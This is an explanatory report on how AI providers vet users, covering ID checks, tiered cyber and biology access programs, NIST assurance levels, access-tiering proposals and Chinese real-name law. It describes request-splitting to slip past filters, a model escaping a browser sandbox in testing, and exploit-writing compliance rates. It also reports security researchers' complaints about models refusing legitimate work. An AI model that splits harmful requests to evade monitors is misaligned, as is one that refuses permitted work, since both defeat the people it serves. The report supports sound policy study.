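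| Anthropic (Claude) | A "small subset" of users, and some organizations | After a flag, during routine checks, or before certain capabilities | Physical government ID and sometimes a selfie; organizations add registration details | The capability, or possibly the account |
| Google (Gemini API) | Paying customers; rarely, an account's administrator | When they set up billing; after suspicious billing activity | Payment method; photo ID with a card or bank statement | Paid models and higher limits; possibly the billing account |
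| Microsoft (Foundry) | Customers who want designated models or weaker safeguards | Before access or the change | Registration form | That model or change |
| Amazon (Bedrock) | First-time users of Anthropic's models | Before first use, on the standard route | Payment method and a form about the company and its plans | Anthropic's models |
| xAI (Grok API) | New customers | At sign-up, and once the credit runs out | Email address; payment | API access |

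What a user must provide can therefore depend more on how they access a model than on which model they use. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists several Claude models, including Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, as open to all Bedrock customers. On this newer route, Amazon doesn't require even the form, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the computers that run the models. Someone who refuses to show Anthropic a passport in the Claude app may still be able to use the same model through an Amazon account with a valid payment card. Smaller API resellers set their own sign-up rules.

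## What more is asked for cybersecurity and biology capabilities?

A payment card may be enough to use Claude through Amazon, but it isn't enough to get help with breaking into a computer. Anthropic and OpenAI offer that help through verified-access programs, which give vetted applicants capabilities that the companies block for everyone else. OpenAI does the same for some biology research. The vetting includes an identity check, which is probably the easiest part for many applicants.

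### What the programs unlock

The blocked work is dual-use. A security team may write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in, to find out how dangerous the flaw is, but a criminal could use the same program. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sorted the blocked requests into two groups. Anthropic blocks requests that almost never have a defensive purpose, such as those for ransomware, even for approved users. It blocks requests that often have a defensive purpose, such as those for exploits, by default but lifts the block for approved defenders.

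A company can switch off the filters that screen a model's requests and answers, or offer a different model trained to refuse less. OpenAI does both. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, complied with 1.5% of the requests with the filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, complied with 95.0%.

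One sample request was for a Mac tool that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's password prompts. Penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their systems and report the weak points, might need such a tool, but so might people who steal logged-in accounts. Of the models OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. For more routine work, such as investigating an incident, OpenAI expects removing the filters to be enough.

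OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, explains why the company restricts access. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. In one test, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had to stop malicious users reliably, and it accepted that they would at first obstruct more legitimate work than it wanted. It planned to use verified access to allow some of that work.

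Anthropic has also looked for ways to give people a model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can prompt a model directly, because they can try to steer it toward harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do that. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can therefore use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return findings and suggested fixes. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released more widely, is the same model with dual-use cyber work blocked.

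### Project Glasswing

At first, Anthropic chose the users of its Mythos models itself. It launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organizations, which could use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) lists those three companies among them. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations, based in over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

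New partners had to meet security requirements, but Anthropic selected them mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Organizations that important, such as Apple, are easy to identify without a selfie check. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need similar capabilities, far more than it could select one by one.

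### Applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications. Until October 6, 2026, it had one access tier and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
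|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Evidence of the work | A description | Credentials, certificates or past reports | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
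| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A ten-person penetration-testing firm that wants Claude to write exploits needs Red Team Access. To get it, the firm must have an API or Enterprise account, and one of its administrators must apply and pass Anthropic's usual identity check for organizations.

A front company could pass it too, so Anthropic also asks for evidence that the firm does the work it describes. One accepted credential is enough, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities. A small firm without one needs several things instead:

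- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Companies with their own testing teams must instead prove that they have a security program, for example with an audit certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic wants evidence that it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A criminal could still register a company, wait a year and recruit two certified testers, but that takes much more effort than borrowing an ID.

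The firm's security matters too, because anyone who took over its account would gain every capability Anthropic had unlocked for it. The firm has to attest that it carries out background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network connections. Its staff must also log in by a method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key that responds only to the genuine website. Anthropic takes the firm's word for the background checks, but it can enforce some other rules. For example, the extra capabilities don't work in its API console until the firm has turned off API keys.

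Defense Access has lighter requirements until December 15, 2026. Until then, users need some form of multi-factor login, and their API keys must expire within seven days. After that date, they will need phishing-resistant login and cannot use API keys. Anthropic recommends instead giving a customer's software short-lived credentials with limited permissions, as described in its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). If one of these credentials is stolen, the thief has little time to use it.

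Members must also let Anthropic retain data from their use of the models so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic exempts internal work by organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. On Amazon Bedrock, only organizations with that existing exemption can join so far, because the program normally requires human review of automated safety flags and Bedrock doesn't yet support it.

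Customers of most other cloud services have to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and run a command that proves they administer it. Going through a cloud company therefore doesn't avoid this check.

Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems, which may be the most awkward rule for the penetration-testing firm because its business is testing other people's. It has to apply again for each service it sells. Its staff may then use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client may receive only finished results that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products that run Claude in the background, but not yet for products whose users can prompt the model. The second review takes about a week, so the firm would wait roughly three weeks in total if Anthropic met its targets. In early December, high demand was making Red Team reviews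 take longer.

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. In June, the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5. Members of Project Glasswing move into the Specialized Access tier without new approval for the current models.

A genuine applicant with good evidence can still be refused because of risks that an identity check would not reveal. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives several possible reasons for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel an organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may be more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.

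### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, now called Daybreak, has had two levels since August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and mostly means fewer refusals from general models. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, and adds access to models trained for security work. OpenAI lists five controls on access: identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use, and legal attestations.

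Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and secure their account before OpenAI will check their ID. According to OpenAI, they must register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical hardware key, after which passwords and text-message codes stop working for that account. OpenAI first announced the hardware key rule for September 1, but later gave existing users until October 1. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. OpenAI may still reject an applicant who completes these steps, because it also considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could contribute to broader cybersecurity.

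OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organizations. A company fills in a form, and the vendor Persona then emails the company's contact to carry out a know-your-business check. OpenAI itself then assesses whether the company is eligible and suitable. OpenAI's guides are less specific than Anthropic's about what evidence is sufficient. Approval for Blue does not include approval for Red, and Red customers must use single sign-on, which routes every login through the company's own identity system.

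Approved customers may use Daybreak only internally, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The extra capabilities stay off after approval until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects, so some customers who are still blocked may have a settings problem.

The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026. It is a version of Astra trained for security work and, like Astra, is rated Critical. In OpenAI's tests, it reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI offered it first to a select group of Red customers and plans to extend it to all of them. For now, an organization needs approval for this model in addition to its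 Red approval. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen login would be of little use from anywhere else.

Individual researchers get access to stronger models from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Anthropic's Defense Access tier includes Mythos, although safeguards still block offensive work. OpenAI says its Blue level reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra or either GPT-6.2 model. In September, the company said Blue users would get Astra's advanced cyber capabilities after a first group of testers, but it was still working on that after GPT-6.2 came out in November.

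Google took part in Project Glasswing as a user of Anthropic's model. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper had outlined similar vetting.

### Access to biology models

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models are for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI limited access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to organizations it trusted and to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners within that group. They had to do beneficial work and have strong security and governance.

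Companies with a Business or Enterprise agreement can request access to GPT-Rosalind, and US university labs have a separate plan with its own eligibility and verification rules. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that joining a workspace that has GPT-Rosalind is not enough, because OpenAI limits access to approved users. OpenAI promises on its application form, *Request access*, that a member of its team will review each submission. One criterion is that the organization does legitimate scientific research.

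These routes all go through an organization or a lab, so an independent biologist with a valid passport and a good project may be unable to get access. A lone security researcher, by contrast, can apply for Daybreak Blue. This may be because security researchers often work alone and can point to flaws they have found and reported, while most biologists have an employer who can vouch for them and supervise the work.

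OpenAI also supports some organizations that work on defenses against biological threats. One of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is developing ways to screen DNA by its function, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, so approval for cyber work doesn't carry over to biology.

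### Complaints from security researchers

The most common complaint is that the models refuse legitimate work. Many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that even vetted researchers had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users. That model complied with only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced work.

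OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which complied with 95.0% of the requests in OpenAI's own test set. The test did not measure how useful the answers were. The improvement also did little for individuals. OpenAI said in August that both levels were open to approved individuals, but it now takes Red applications only from organizations, although a few individuals have access as an exception. On the same test, an individual with Blue access and GPT-5.6 Sol would have got help with about one request in fifty.

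OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate tasks for other users, including some long-running agent tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. It said it would keep adjusting the safeguards and widen access through Daybreak.

OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologized, but those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back. As with its ordinary ID checks, OpenAI doesn't let support staff overturn or explain a failed result. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

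Anthropic said in July that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. It offered a form for reports and appeals. Rejected applicants can now also reapply after seven days, and those who qualify only for a lower tier can use that tier in the meantime. As the program changed, Anthropic's target for a decision went from two business days in July to seven in October, and then to the separate targets for each tier.

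The companies' guides don't give the number of applications, approvals or refusals, so it is hard to judge how often either company turns away legitimate defenders. The published counts cover small groups that the companies admitted early, including the roughly 200 organizations in Project Glasswing and, according to CyberMaterial, about 30 partners that had an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June.

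## How strict should the check be for each level of risk?

Someone who wants Claude to write exploits has to prove far more than someone who wants help with an email. For each level of risk, a provider has to decide how sure it must be of a user's identity and what else it needs to know about them. NIST's digital identity standard gives detailed rules for verifying identity. Proposals from AI and biosecurity researchers deal more with what the user wants to do and who will be accountable for it.

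### NIST's three levels

Temoshok and colleagues grade ID evidence as fair, strong or superior, depending on how carefully the issuer checked the holder's identity and how well others can test the evidence. A bank or mobile phone account can count as fair. A driver's license is strong because it has a portrait and the issuer follows written procedures under public oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also carries the issuer's digital signature, which software can verify.

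The table summarizes NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*. The comparison with the issuer's records or another reliable source applies at every level.

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One item of any grade | One superior item, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Proof that it belongs to the applicant | For example, a code sent to a confirmed address, a login to a linked account, or a face match | For example, a face match, a comparison by trained staff, or a code mailed to a confirmed postal address | A match with the applicant's face or another biometric, which the provider then keeps a sample of |
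| Setting | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site, with a trained agent present or on video at a kiosk the provider controls |
| Intended to stop | Mass automated sign-ups and invented identities | Also basic forgeries and stolen documents | Also sophisticated forgeries and deception |

A photographed driver's license and a selfie don't reach IAL2 on their own, because a license is only one piece of strong evidence. A passport can be enough by itself if software reads the chip and verifies the signature. Otherwise it counts as strong evidence, like the license. The ID and selfie checks at OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore need another check to reach IAL2, such as one of the applicant's phone account.

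The EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification also has three levels: low, substantial and high. They correspond only roughly to NIST's because each level covers an electronic ID as a whole, including how its holder logs in, while NIST grades the login separately.

### How an organization picks a level

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* sets out a five-step method. An organization describes its service and user groups, estimates the harm an intruder could do as a member of each group, picks an assurance level for each group, adjusts it, and keeps measuring how well it works. At a water treatment plant, for example, technicians who control the equipment and auditors who inspect the records need separate assessments.

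The organization rates the possible harm as low, moderate or high in at least five categories, including financial loss and danger to life. It can then use the worst rating or a weighted average as the overall rating. A low overall rating leads to identity assurance level 1 (IAL1), moderate to IAL2 and high to IAL3. A service that can work without personal information needs no identity check.

This result is only a starting point. The organization must consider whether the check would intrude on privacy, drive away legitimate users or miss the threats it faces, and may raise or lower the level accordingly. It can also replace one safeguard with another. In an example from Temoshok and colleagues, a payment service accepts weaker ID from people who lack the usual documents, but reviews their transactions more strictly. Cost is not a formal input, but an organization that changes a level because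 of cost must document the decision. Afterward, it should track how many people fail the check, how many give up, and how much fraud still gets through.

Under NIST's method, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would require IAL3, so every user would have to visit an office or a kiosk. That would suit AI poorly, because the method rates the harm from an intruder who defeats the identity system, while the person misusing a model may be the account's rightful owner. Meeting applicants in person makes their identity more certain but reveals little about what they plan to do. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues does not cover who is suitable for a service. For dangerous capabilities, evidence about the applicant's work may therefore be more useful than a stricter ID check.

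### Proposals for grading access to AI

Researchers were considering ways to vet users before companies asked for IDs. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) points out that developers can control a model's use through procedures as well as software. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and refuse those who plan to use it that way. Later proposals differ on what should determine how strict the vetting is.

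Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort whole AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system for learning, even anonymously. Tier 2 systems, for research and development, would require more identification as their capability rises, and Tier 3 systems would be open only to vetted organizations. Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is for, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings sets the tier, so a developer can't avoid Tier 3 by calling a powerful model educational. They want an independent body to certify the ratings. Their rule would greatly restrict public access to frontier models, which ChatGPT and Claude now provide, so a student who wanted help with an essay would have to use a weaker model.

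The alternative is to match the check to the risk of what the user asks for. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, would require an ID for moderately risky content such as gene-editing protocols, and a biosafety certificate for high-risk content such as details of viral surface proteins. Most content would stay open, so the student would never notice the system. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He puts the one-time cost of an ID check at under $2 per user, not counting the user's time.

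This approach depends on recognizing risky content reliably. A provider can use filters, but they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit this difference. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that isolates knowledge of fields such as virology and cybersecurity, so a developer could offer different versions of a model to different users. The experiments used models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

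In cybersecurity, some proposals also consider how much good a user could do. The researchers who coined the term "differential access" in 2025 describe it in Lawfare as a strategy to tilt the balance of cybersecurity toward defense. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few defenders who can keep the model secure and whose work many other people depend on. A maker of operating systems might get almost unrestricted access. A small security firm might get help with test exploits but not with planning a whole attack.

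These criteria favor big companies. Baloo, an executive at the security firm Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* finds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved in the companies' programs than big technology firms. A developer can partly make up for this by admitting suppliers whose products protect hospitals and water utilities, but the hospitals and utilities still have to install the suppliers' fixes.

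### Grading biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes checks that depend on both the tool's risk, rated on four levels, and the kind of access. A model that predicts whether proteins will interact is at level 1, and anyone may download it. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments is at level 4. To download that model, a user would need a specific project, supported by evidence such as a grant document or a colleague who knows the plans. To use it through an API, where the host can watch for misuse, a legitimate reason would be enough. Carter and Butchello also suggest extra verification for people who send unusually many queries.

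In their framework, an institutional email address or other sign of affiliation comes before a government ID, which is only one option for the stricter checks. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) relies on institutions even more. A researcher would apply through a university or company, which would vouch for them and could lose its access if it vouched carelessly. The host would decide which institutions to trust, and would be stricter for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model.

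A provider could also restrict the data others use to build such tools. Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), proposes giving legitimate scientists access to the datasets most relevant to misuse while limiting access for everyone else.

In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium doubts that managed access suits current tools. It argues that without well-defined threat models, it is unclear which tools need restrictions or who should qualify for access, and that the academic groups that develop many of the tools couldn't afford to run the checks. Carter and Butchello accept that the stricter checks need extra money and staff, and want funders to help pay for hosting. That could solve the cost problem, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement over which tools are dangerous.

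### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below combines ideas from these proposals. It is an illustration, not any company's policy.

| Rung | What the user provides | Example uses |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | Homework help, translation, drafting |
| Contact or payment check | A phone number or payment card | A small app built on the API |
| Identity check | A government ID that matches the person; for a company, its registration | Fine-tuning, very high volumes of requests |
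| Identity and role | Also a relevant employer, publications or a professional certificate | Analyzing malware, designing viruses for gene therapy |
| In-depth vetting | Also a specific project, an organization that answers for the user, secure systems and consent to monitoring | Writing exploits, predicting how mutations change a dangerous pathogen |

Users would face a stricter check only when they wanted something at a higher risk level, so a biologist could still translate a letter without showing an ID. A use could also move up a level if the user wanted to download the model instead of using it through an API. Some requests, such as those for ransomware, would stay off-limits to everyone.

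### Weighing the costs and benefits

Suppose that misuse of one capability causes $50 million of harm a year, and that a basic identity check would prevent 40% of it, or $20 million. The check costs each of 100,000 honest applicants $30 in time and trouble, or $3 million in total. It also wrongly refuses 3,000 of them, who lose $2,000 each, or $6 million in total. The combined cost is $9 million, so the net gain is $11 million. These figures and those for the two alternatives in the table are invented.

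| | Basic check for everyone | Stricter check for everyone | Basic check for risky requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 40%, or $20 million | 50%, or $25 million | 40%, or $20 million |
| Time and trouble | 100,000 × $30 = $3 million | 100,000 × $60 = $6 million | 10,000 × $30 = $0.3 million |
| Wrongful refusals | 3,000 × $2,000 = $6 million | 6,000 × $2,000 = $12 million | 300 × $2,000 = $0.6 million |
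| Net gain | $11 million | $7 million | $19.1 million |

The stricter check's benefits still exceed its costs, but it is worse than the basic check because it prevents an extra $5 million of harm at an extra cost of $9 million. Each increase in strictness should prevent more harm than it adds in cost. The last column shows the advantage of grading checks by risk. If all the harm comes through requests that only 10,000 honest people need to make, and the provider can recognize those requests, it can leave the other 90,000 alone.

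The result depends most on the share of harm prevented. The basic check for everyone breaks even if it prevents 18% of the harm, since its $9 million cost is 18% of the $50 million in harm. If half of the misuse it blocked moved to downloadable models, the gain would fall to $10 million and barely cover the cost. The example leaves out vendors' fees and the risk that someone steals the stored IDs.

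For rare disasters, the arithmetic is the same but the inputs are much less certain. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $50 billion catastrophe also has an expected cost of $50 million a year. But a provider could run a check for decades without seeing such an event, so it couldn't learn from experience whether the check cut the risk by 40% or not at all.

### Objections

A graded system needs a risk rating for each capability, and those ratings are uncertain. Toh and Jain would give the most weight to tests of dangerous capabilities, and would provisionally move an AI system up a tier if its developer had not yet shown it to be safe. This caution means that honest users of an overrated system face unnecessary checks. For a hosted model, it is still easier to justify than releasing the weights and trying to recall them, because the provider can relax the rules later.

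Attackers can also split up a dangerous request, as some bank customers split up large payments. A model might refuse to explain how to change a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but answer a series of ordinary questions about antibodies and surface proteins. Wybitul would restrict the parts as well, so that an attacker would need real credentials instead of clever wording. He concedes that this may fail when every part is essential to harmless work. A provider can also look for suspicious combinations of requests over time. A verified identity helps it connect requests from several accounts, but it won't see the questions the attacker asked a competitor's model.

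Feldman and colleagues accept that a user's identity reveals little about their intent, and would compare what users do with what they said they would do. If a vaccine developer generated sequences resembling influenza proteins, a reviewer could confirm that this fit the project. The same sequences from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation. In their view, identity checks alone miss gradual misuse, but monitoring can't show who was responsible unless users have been identified. Using both may still not stop an insider whose real project provides cover for a harmful one.

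Finally, the requirements may become stricter over time. A provider gets blamed when someone misuses its model, but rarely hears from the honest people it turned away. If it keeps fixed capability thresholds while models improve, ordinary products will also end up in the restricted tiers. Wybitul suggests that a provider can reserve checks for requests it would otherwise refuse, so that they give honest users a new option without taking anything away. This works only if the provider doesn't start refusing more requests in order to require more checks.

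Companies have recently both loosened and tightened access. Microsoft soon lifted its limits on GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI closed Daybreak Red to individual applicants. NIST recommends tracking failed and abandoned checks. An AI company that did so could find out when a check was turning away too many honest users, but it would also need to estimate how much misuse the check prevented before it could tell whether to drop it.

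## What must users of generative AI in China prove about themselves?

Chinese law requires companies to practice real-name registration, which means tying a user's online account to a verified identity. For the user, this can involve only entering a code sent to their phone. The requirement is the same whether someone wants help with homework or wants to analyze malware. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, decide for themselves which users to check, and they ask more of people who want riskier capabilities.

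### Which rule applies to which service

The Cybersecurity Law, the oldest of the three main texts, took effect in 2017, and an amended version followed on January 1, 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 26 covers companies that provide internet access, domain names, phone lines, publishing or instant messaging. These companies must require users to provide their true identity information and refuse service to anyone who withholds it. Article 26 doesn't mention AI, and a chatbot that answers one person in private is not clearly a publishing or messaging service.

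Rules on "deep synthesis" filled most of that gap in January 2023. Article 23 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines the term to cover generated text, including question-and-answer dialogue, as well as deepfakes. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities by means such as a mobile phone number, an ID card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. It also bars providers from offering publishing features to unverified users. It doesn't explicitly bar those users from chatting, so a provider might argue that it can let people try a chatbot before verifying them, as long as they can't post anything.

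In April 2023 regulators proposed a rule that would have made that argument harder to make. Article 9 of AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) would have required users of generative AI to provide real identity information, and Article 5 counted companies that offer a model through an API as providers. The final text, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August without the identity requirement. Its Article 9 only requires providers to sign a service agreement with registered users.

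The law firm Han Kun (2023) says regulators substantially revised the measures after public comments and made the final version more tolerant of immature services, which could explain why the clause disappeared. The regulators may also have thought it redundant, because the deep synthesis provisions already had one. Those provisions still apply. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) listed their real-identity verification requirement among the duties that AI companion services must continue to meet.

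Article 11 of the Interim Measures also forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. This gives a company a reason not to ask for an ID card scan when a phone number is enough.

| Service in mainland China | What the provider must do about identity | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line, internet access, publishing or messaging | Require true identity information, or refuse service | Cybersecurity Law, Article 26 |
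| Chatbot or image generator | Verify users' real identities, and keep unverified users from publishing | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 9 |
| Any generative AI service for the public, including an API | Sign an agreement with registered users | Interim Measures, Articles 9 and 22 |
| AI companion | Also collect the user's age and other necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact | 2026 companion rules, Article 12 |
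| Model that an organization uses without offering it to the public | Nothing under the Interim Measures | Interim Measures, Article 2 |

When one company builds an app on another's model, the app maker probably has to verify the users. The deep synthesis provisions put that duty on the service provider and treat a company that only supplies the technology as a "technical supporter," which has fewer obligations.

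### How a phone number stands in for an ID card

A Chinese phone company must verify a customer's identity before providing a line. An AI app can rely on that check by sending a code to the user's phone number and having the user enter it. The app then has a number that can be traced to a named person, but it has not checked an ID card and may not have the person's name.

The police could identify the person behind an account by asking the app's operator for the phone number and the phone company for the subscriber. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires both companies to help the police and the state security agencies when they lawfully investigate crimes or protect national security. OpenAI also asks new API developers for a phone number, but the number may not identify the developer in a country where people can buy a SIM card without showing ID.

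The code proves only that the user can read messages on that phone. A child can borrow a parent's phone, and a criminal can use a SIM card registered to someone else or to nobody. Such cards were still a problem in early 2026, when China proposed a law to disrupt the supply of anonymous SIM cards and bank accounts, according to Caixin Global's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026). By then, the Cybersecurity Law had required identity information for phone lines for more than eight years.

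### What Chinese AI companies ask of developers

Developers may face a fuller identity check than people who only use chatbots. PPIO, a Chinese platform that hosts models such as DeepSeek's, lists real-name certification as a step in account setup, before the customer adds money and creates an API key. Customers can certify as individuals or companies.

Foreigners often have to prove less, if they can sign up at all. JadeGate's *Chinese LLM API Authentication* (2026), an anonymous guide, describes one tester's attempts to register from the United States in March 2026. The companies may have changed their rules since.

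| Provider | What a customer in the US needed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An email address |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | An email address or phone number |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen) | An email address and a phone number, which could be foreign |
| MiniMax | An email address and a phone number, then two or three business days for manual approval |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | More identity checks than Alibaba Cloud |
| Baidu (ERNIE) | A Chinese phone number |
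| ByteDance (Doubao) | A Chinese phone number and a Chinese ID |

The differences may reflect where each company sells its models. The Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company can set up a separate site with fewer checks for everyone else. Zhipu did this. According to JadeGate, its international site needed only an email address, while its Chinese site might require a Chinese phone number. ByteDance and Baidu had no such route for foreigners. Someone without Chinese identity documents could still reach some of their models through OpenRouter, a US-based reseller that requires no Chinese registration.

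DeepSeek's API terms apply to both individual and business developers. They contain no identity check of their own and refer to the company's general terms for account rules (DeepSeek, 2025). They make developers responsible for managing their own users. They also explicitly allow distillation, so DeepSeek has less reason than Anthropic to find out whether one competitor is behind thousands of accounts.

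### The national online identity service

Since July 15, 2025, people in China have been able to prove their identity to a website through a state service, without showing the website a document. China's Ministry of Public Security sets out the rules for the service in *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025). A person who applies with a valid ID receives a network number and a network certificate. The number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the person but contains no readable personal details. The certificate is a digital credential that carries the number, along with identity information in a form that websites can't read.

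When a website has to verify a user's identity, the user can present the number or certificate instead of an ID card, and the state service checks it. If the website has no legal need to keep the ID details, Article 8 allows the service to return only the result of the check. Article 7 forbids the website to ask for readable identity details as well, unless another law requires them or the user agrees. For children and elderly people, the service may also tell the website about the user's age so that the website can meet its legal duties.

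An AI company could use this service to meet its duty under the deep synthesis provisions. It would know that a real person had registered but would not hold their name, ID number or portrait. Hackers could not steal those details from the company, although it would still hold the user's conversations.

The state's service can still link a number to a person, even though the website can't, because it has to know whose number it is checking. It probably also learns which website asked and when, so it could build up a list of the websites a person has joined, although it doesn't need to see what they type there. With a phone check, that information is spread across phone companies and websites.

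Article 9 of the ministry's rules allows the service to collect only the data it needs. Without a person's separate consent, the service may not pass the data on or use it for anything except registering and verifying identities. The article makes an exception where other laws or regulations provide otherwise. The government can still identify a person who uses the number to hide their identity from a website.

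The service is formally voluntary, both for people deciding whether to apply and for websites deciding whether to connect. A connected website must give equal service to users who verify themselves in other ways. However, someone who refuses the network number still has to give a phone number or ID wherever the law requires a real name.

Many foreigners may not have this choice. China's Ministry of Public Security lists documents including Chinese ID cards, permits for residents of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and the ID card for foreigners with permanent residence, but it does not list ordinary foreign passports. A visiting researcher would probably have to verify their identity in another way.

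### The 2026 rules on AI companions

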